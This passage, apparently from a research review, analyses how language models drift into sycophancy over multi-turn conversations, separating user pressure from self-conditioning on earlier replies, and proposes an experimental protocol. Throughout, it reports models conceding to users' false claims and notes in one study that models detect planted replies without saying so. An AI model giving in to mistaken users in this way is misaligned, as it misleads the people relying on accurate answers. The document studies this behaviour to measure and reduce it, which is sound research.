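The test in the last column addresses this problem. The researchers reduced the pool to 200 questions so that the same ones came up in many conversations. They kept the questions that had appeared both after a reply that showed the behaviour and after one that didn't. With the question held fixed, hallucination hardly carried over and the effect on refusal was much smaller than in the main test, but sycophancy still carried over by 13 to 20 points. The paper seems to have swapped the labels of two rows in this table, but this doesn't change the differences. The comparison with the first column is inexact because that column averages three models.

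This is the best evidence here that one sycophantic reply makes another more likely, but it doesn't establish causation. The researchers didn't assign or rewrite the previous reply. Conversations in which the model had just given in also contained different earlier questions, some of which may have affected the model directly. Simhi and colleagues call this test direct evidence that earlier replies shape later ones, but acknowledge that their work doesn't strictly demonstrate causality.

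Even if the effect is causal, it may not produce much drift. If only the previous reply mattered, a model that concedes to a confident but mistaken user 11% of the time after holding firm and 25% after conceding would start at 11% and level off at about 13%. With the unsure user, the rate would rise from 23% to about 34%. The invented example produced a much steeper curve because a single concession raised the rate to 60% permanently, whereas here the model can return to its starting rate as soon as it holds firm once. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back also had some influence, but much less than the latest one.

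The effect also varied between larger models. In the main test, the difference for the confident user was 5 points for GPT-5 and about −1 for Claude Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 showed no carryover there. For the unsure user, the difference was 23 points for GPT-5 and 40 for Opus 4.5.

Simhi and colleagues also looked inside the open models, averaging the activations for replies with and without each behaviour and measuring the angle between the two averages. Behaviours with a larger angle carried over more strongly (a rank correlation of 0.78), and they describe the model as caught in a "geometric trap". But when the questions were shuffled, most of the carryover disappeared while the angles stayed about the same, so a large angle alone is evidently not enough to keep a model repeating what it did before.

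### Shifts after reading, without persuasion

A model's position can also move towards a view that nobody in the conversation has said they want it to hold. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models 51 political survey questions before and after the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. Half the material leaned conservative and half progressive. In another condition, the models searched for material on the same subjects and wrote a report. The researchers also had pairs of models debate or try to persuade each other over ten rounds, using moral dilemmas and safety questions instead of the political survey.

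The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, for the four models tested in every condition.

| Model | Reading | Research | Debate | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 54.7 | 72.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 10.6 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 |

Persuasion appears to have a much larger effect than reading, at least for GPT-5, but the researchers used different questions for each, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Grok 4, which took part only in reading and research, changed 27.2% of its positions after reading. Some answers would probably have changed if the researchers had just asked again, and they don't report how many. But random changes wouldn't have a consistent direction, and the researchers report that reading moved the models' stated positions towards the politics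 of the material.

Changes caused by reading aren't self-conditioning, because other people wrote the text. In the research condition, the models' own notes and reports were added to the context, and every model changed less than it did from reading. This provides no evidence that the models' own words caused the changes, although the research agents also took in far less text, mostly short excerpts and summaries.

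For the conservative texts the researchers examined more closely, longer passages generally led to larger shifts. With progressive texts, a shift usually came early or not at all. A model's shift can therefore grow because it has read more one-sided text, even when there is no user to please and it has made no earlier concession.

Geng and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of the texts mattered. For each of ten survey questions, they masked up to 200 sentences closest to it in meaning. This didn't consistently reduce the shifts, and they conclude that a text's general framing matters more than specific information about the topic. But a long book may make the same point in many other sentences, and the researchers acknowledge that their similarity measure doesn't fully capture which sentences are relevant.

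These results make it harder to interpret studies in which a user argues for one side. The user signals which answer they want and also adds reasons for it to the context. If the model then moves towards the user's view, it may be seeking approval, responding to the arguments as it would if they came from a book, or continuing from its own earlier concessions.

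## Experiments that can separate the two causes

A full design for separating the influence of the user from the influence of the model's own replies crosses three kinds of user with five kinds of history. The user approves of the model's answers, stays neutral, or opposes them. The history contains the model's own replies, a healed version of them, placeholders (an assistant-omitted history), another model's replies, or filler of matching length.

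Nobody appears to have run all fifteen combinations. Kumaran and colleagues crossed agreeing, opposing and neutral advice with a visible or hidden first answer, but their conversations had only two turns. Each comparison in the full design also changes something besides the cause it isolates:

| Comparison | Cause it isolates | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing or neutral user, own history | Pressure, including its effect through earlier replies | The earlier replies themselves |
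| Opposing or neutral user, healed history | Pressure on the current reply | The information in the context, if objections contain answers or arguments |
| Approving or neutral user, own history | Approval | The evidence that the answer was right, since praise may imply it |
| Own or healed history, neutral user | The model's own errors | The number of correct answers it can copy |
| Own or another model's history | Whether it matters that the words are the model's own | Quality, style and length |
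| Omitted history or filler | Length | How natural the conversation looks |

Healing replaces the wrong answers in the history with correct ones, which the model can copy. Replacing all the assistant's replies with placeholders removes the wrong answers without adding correct ones. If accuracy rises as much with placeholders as with healed replies, removing the errors was probably enough.

Conversations with approving users are the least useful for separating the two causes, because approval and self-conditioning usually push the model toward the same answer. When the museum visitor is pleased with £180, both make the model more likely to repeat it. When a user disagrees, the two causes push toward different answers until the model first concedes, and then both push toward the user's answer.

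### The ten-turn example with a neutral user

In the earlier ten-turn example, the model's chance of conceding to an opposing user was 10% per turn at first and 60% after its first concession. Suppose a neutral user discusses the same subject without ever endorsing the false claim. The model now has only a 2% chance per turn of asserting the claim for the first time, but once it has done so, the chance is again 60%. Its overall rate at turn t is 0.6 − 0.58 × 0.98^(t−1). With a healed history, the model always keeps its starting rate, because a correct reply has replaced every concession. The rates at turn 10 are:

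| | Own history | Healed history |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing user | 40.6% | 10% |
| Neutral user | 11.6% | 2% |

A researcher who subtracts the neutral-user rate in ordinary conversations would attribute 29 percentage points to pressure, but only 8 after first removing the model's concessions from the histories. Both calculations are correct. The 29 points include everything the pressure caused over ten turns, while the 8 points are its effect on a model whose history contains no concessions.

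The user's pressure produces most of the 21-point gap indirectly, through the model's own replies. By the start of turn 10, the model has conceded at least once in 61% of conversations with the opposing user, compared with 17% with the neutral user. Each first concession then leads the model to keep conceding.

Real models don't have such constant rates. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), users pushed for an answer three times. In 84% of the 2,453 conversations where the model ended up adopting that answer, it first did so right after the first push. With the invented rates, that share would be 31%. Concessions were also often temporary. In conversations where the user's mood changed, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had dropped more than half of their earlier concessions by turn 4. An experiment on real models should therefore record every turn, because the rate at turn 10 wouldn't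 necessarily show the early concession or the later recovery.

### Direct and mediated effects

In causal inference, a mediator is an intermediate step between a cause and an outcome. Here the cause is the user's behaviour, the mediator is the model's earlier replies, and the outcome is whether the model concedes at turn 10. Let Y(u, h) be the rate of concession with user u and reply history h, and let H(u) be the reply history that normally arises with that user.

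| Effect | Definition | Size in the example (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(opposing, H(opposing)) − Y(neutral, H(neutral)) | 29.0 |
| Controlled direct | Y(opposing, healed) − Y(neutral, healed) | 8.0 |
| Natural direct | Y(opposing, H(neutral)) − Y(neutral, H(neutral)) | 6.7 |
| Natural indirect | Y(opposing, H(opposing)) − Y(opposing, H(neutral)) | 22.3 |

*On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) traces the natural effects to work by Robins and Greenland in 1992. Pearl gave them their current name in 2001. Unlike the controlled direct effect, they split the total effect exactly into two parts. They require the unusual combination of an opposing user and the replies the model would have given a neutral user. About 17% of the histories with those replies contain a concession, so the rate for this combination would be 0.83 × 10% + 0.17 × 60%, or about 18.3%.

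The 21-point gap equals the total effect minus the controlled direct effect, which makes it a different quantity from the natural indirect effect, though the two are close. *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators* (2020) describes a decomposition by VanderWeele, which shows that this difference mixes mediation with interaction. The example has an interaction because pressure adds 8 points before a concession and nothing after one, when the rate is 60% with either user. By VanderWeele's method, the 21 points are 25.9 points of mediation alone minus 4.9 points of interaction.

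### What the calculation assumes

Randomly assigning the user's behaviour doesn't randomise the model's replies, a general problem that Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) discuss in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*. Some questions invite concessions throughout a conversation, so comparing conversations with and without an earlier concession can exaggerate self-conditioning, as with Simhi and colleagues' carryover figures. Experimenters avoid this by assigning the history themselves and using the same questions in every condition.

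According to *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016), researchers estimating natural effects usually also assume that, after accounting for measured background factors, the outcome under one treatment is independent of the mediator under another. Ordinary experiments can't check this, because no subject receives both treatments at once. With a language model, the experimenter can build the missing combination by placing replies from neutral conversations between an opposing user's messages. But the transcript may make little sense, because the replies would ignore the user's objections.

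*Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) explains that the treatment must also not change anything else that affects both the mediator and the outcome. A user who adapts violates this condition. If the opposing user introduces a new argument at turn 5, that argument can influence both the later replies and the answer at turn 10. With a fixed script, the argument is part of the treatment.

Experimenters can safely ask a language model the same question in every condition, provided that they switch off any memory feature. This is an advantage over experiments that put the same person through several conditions, which have to assume that earlier tasks don't affect later ones. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) calls that a strong assumption.

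### Controls that aren't neutral

A neutral user has to keep the conversation going without hinting that an answer was wrong, which is hard. In an experiment cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), asking only "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Even repeating a question can signal doubt. It is better to ask for something that depends on the earlier answer. For example, the museum visitor could ask how much money to bring for the tickets, which requires the total without questioning it.

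A control can also bias the result in the opposite direction. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated what a user does (ask again, agree or object) from any answer the user supplies. Its main request to answer again told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, and that instruction could itself make a model keep an error.

Huang and Zhang (2026) ran the cleanest control so far in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They gave eleven commercial models a question, an answer already in the conversation, and a line of pushback followed by a request to answer again. In the control, they deleted only the pushback. The effect of the pushback is how much more often the models changed their answers than in the control. Of the 14 earlier test designs they compared, seven had a partial version of this control and none had a full one.

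The control matters because models change some answers even without pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers this way on the harder arithmetic problems, and measuring sycophancy by the ordinary flip rate would include all of those changes.

Huang and Zhang also found that the effect of a user's opposition depends on the form it takes. A fairly confident statement of the opposite opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38.1 points, while a mild objection that named no alternative raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7. Across ten models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other (an average rank correlation of −0.01). A careful experiment would therefore include objections both with and without an alternative answer.

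Experimenters should collect the neutral and opposing conditions at the same time, because a control from another month could differ for reasons unrelated to the user. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested leading questions like the one in its title. On a retest, 22 of the 91 models crossed the threshold for a significant effect, although the models' ranking barely changed.

A synthetic context can also serve as a control. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 people and tested how agreeable five models were when giving personal advice. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with a real user's chats in its context, but also 15% more agreeable with synthetic chats that didn't come from any user. Much of the increase therefore didn't depend on information about the user. GPT-4.1 Mini had written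 all the replies in the real chats, so the experiment doesn't measure self-conditioning in the other four models.

### Replies that don't fit the conversation

Editing the history can leave the user responding to something the model no longer appears to have written. In a healed history, the user might write "so you agree that it's weight sensors" just after a reply that denies it. The model may then correct the user because the remark is plainly false, and healing will seem to have made the model more resistant. A script of self-contained messages avoids this problem but is less realistic, since real users in the logs that Huang and colleagues studied often referred back to earlier turns.

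Models may also recognise replies that aren't theirs. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced assistant turns with text from other sources and asked 14 models about the replacements. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, had an AUROC of 0.80, which means it would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the change, so a model's silence is poor evidence that it accepted the planted text as its own.

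An unlikely reply can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to the user. Huang and Zhang sometimes used an answer that the model rarely gave. After a user stated a confident opinion, nine of ten models returned to their usual answer at a rate 33 to 77 points above the control. The models returned almost regardless of what the user wrote. Replacing a usual answer with another draw of the same answer made almost no difference.

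This suggests filling an edited history with replies that the same model wrote to the same question in other runs. The replacements should be about as detailed as the originals. When Huang and Zhang planted an answer that a model rarely gave, without pushback, models kept it more often with an explanation than as a bare verdict.

### Simulated users who adapt

Long fixed scripts sound unnatural, so many tests, including SPINE, use a simulated user who responds to the model's replies. Both parties then shape the conversation. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) points out that randomly assigning a type of conversation measures the effect of that assignment, but not the effect of any particular message that follows.

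The problem is worse if the simulated user doesn't react as people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Xindi Huang, 2026) used logged conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's stated position. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

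Luna's reactions depended much more than real users' on whether the assistant was right. Luna pushed back against 49% of challenges judged incorrect and 21% of those judged correct. It also pushed back against 58% of endorsements judged incorrect and 16% of those judged correct, so it often disputed the claim it was supposed to hold. For real users, the gap was only about 5 points in each case. This analysis was unplanned and relied on model judges that agreed only moderately about correctness, but the difference between Luna and real users is large.

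With a simulator like Luna, correcting the model's earlier answers would also reduce the pressure on it, because correct replies would draw fewer objections. The model would then seem more resistant partly because it faced less pushback. Simulators have this fault to different degrees. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 adjusted their pushback to the assistant's stance about as much as real users did, though they pushed back far more often overall.

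Simulated users can also make tasks too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same kind of tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

More reassuringly, Pulipaka and colleagues found that sycophancy rates hardly changed when they tried three different simulators with three assistants (67–72% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example). But each rate came from only 100 conversations, so the test could easily have missed a difference of 10 points. The simulators also worked from the same scenarios, and agreement among them doesn't show that any of them behaves like a person.

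### Judges who read the transcript

The conversation history may influence a judge who reads all of it before deciding whether the final reply is a concession. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) tested this with role-playing conversations. The same weak reply received a lower score after good replies than after poor ones, apparently because of the contrast. If judges of sycophancy behave the same way, concessions will look worse after a healed history, and the experiment will understate the benefit of healing.

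Dongre and colleagues used a model judge that read the full history, as many judges do. For factual questions, experimenters can avoid the problem by showing the judge only the question, the correct answer and the final reply. They would have to ask the model for a self-contained answer, since a judge can't interpret "as I said before" without the history.

### What logs of real conversations can show

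Researchers can edit an assistant's replies in logged conversations with real users and rerun the conversations, as Li and colleagues did with simulated ones. But the user's messages can't change in response to the edits.

The same method works for the user's messages. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) rewrote single messages from people working with an AI coach and kept the preceding conversation fixed, because fully simulated conversations had differed from human ones. Combining both kinds of edit would give a version of the four-condition test on real conversations. The last user message could be the original objection or a neutral rewrite, and the assistant's replies could be original or healed. But the user's earlier objections would stay in the context, so the rewrite would remove only the latest pressure.

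In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini answer the last message of 180 logged conversations with and without the earlier turns. In an estimated 44.7% of cases, the two answers differed enough to affect what the user might do. Replacing the earlier turns with a short summary reduced this to 30.8% and almost eliminated the average difference in quality. Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition, so some of these differences are random. The comparison also can't isolate self-conditioning, because removing the earlier turns removes the user's own facts along with the earlier answers.

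A fresh session is more informative if the experimenter restates all the facts. An error that recurs in the fresh session probably doesn't depend on the old conversation. Tran examined 81 errors by Qwen2.5-7B that remained after one request to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them and a fresh chat corrected none, while supplying the right answer corrected 75–95%. In a log, it could easily look as if the model made errors like these by following its earlier answers, but it would have made them anyway.

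If the error disappears in the fresh session, something about the old conversation probably caused it, but the comparison can't show what. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested three older models on tracking changing quantities, such as warehouse stock, over 100 turns. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions didn't get harder. When a program replaced the conversation with a correct summary before each turn, accuracy was 52 to 59 points higher. But the summary shortened the context, removed the old replies and supplied the right figures all at once, so the result doesn't show how much each change helped.

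### A minimal protocol

A basic test needs only the four conditions in the ten-turn example:

1. Choose questions with checkable answers that the model usually gets right in a fresh session, and record how often it does.
2. Write ten self-contained user messages for each question. Make an opposing version by adding one sentence to each message that asserts the same false answer, and leave the rest unchanged.
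3. Run both versions and save the model's replies.
4. Have the model write its tenth reply several times from the original history and several times from a healed one. To heal a history, replace each wrong reply with a correct one of similar length that the model wrote at the same point in another run.
5. Have a judge score the final replies without seeing the history or the condition.

The results give five readings:

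| Reading | Calculation | What a large value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of pressure | Opposing − neutral, own history | The user's behaviour causes drift, directly or through earlier replies |
| Direct effect of pressure | Opposing − neutral, healed history | The model gives way to the current pressure even without an earlier concession |
| Effect that depends on earlier replies | Total − direct | Concessions lead to more concessions |
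| Self-conditioning without pressure | Own − healed, neutral user | The model follows its own errors |
| Effect of length | Turn 10 − turn 1, neutral user, healed history | Long-context degradation |

A large direct effect wouldn't prove that the model was seeking approval, because the added sentence also puts the false answer in the context. An extra condition, modelled on Yao and colleagues' control sentence, could help separate the two by having the neutral user mention that answer without endorsing it. If the model adopts it nearly as often, the answer's presence in the context explains more of the effect than the user's wishes do.

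With rates like those in the example and 500 independent conversations per condition, the 95% margins of error would be about 3 percentage points for the direct effect, 5 for the total effect and 6 for the difference between them. Repeated replies to the same conversation aren't independent, so a researcher with a limited budget should add new questions before rerunning old ones.
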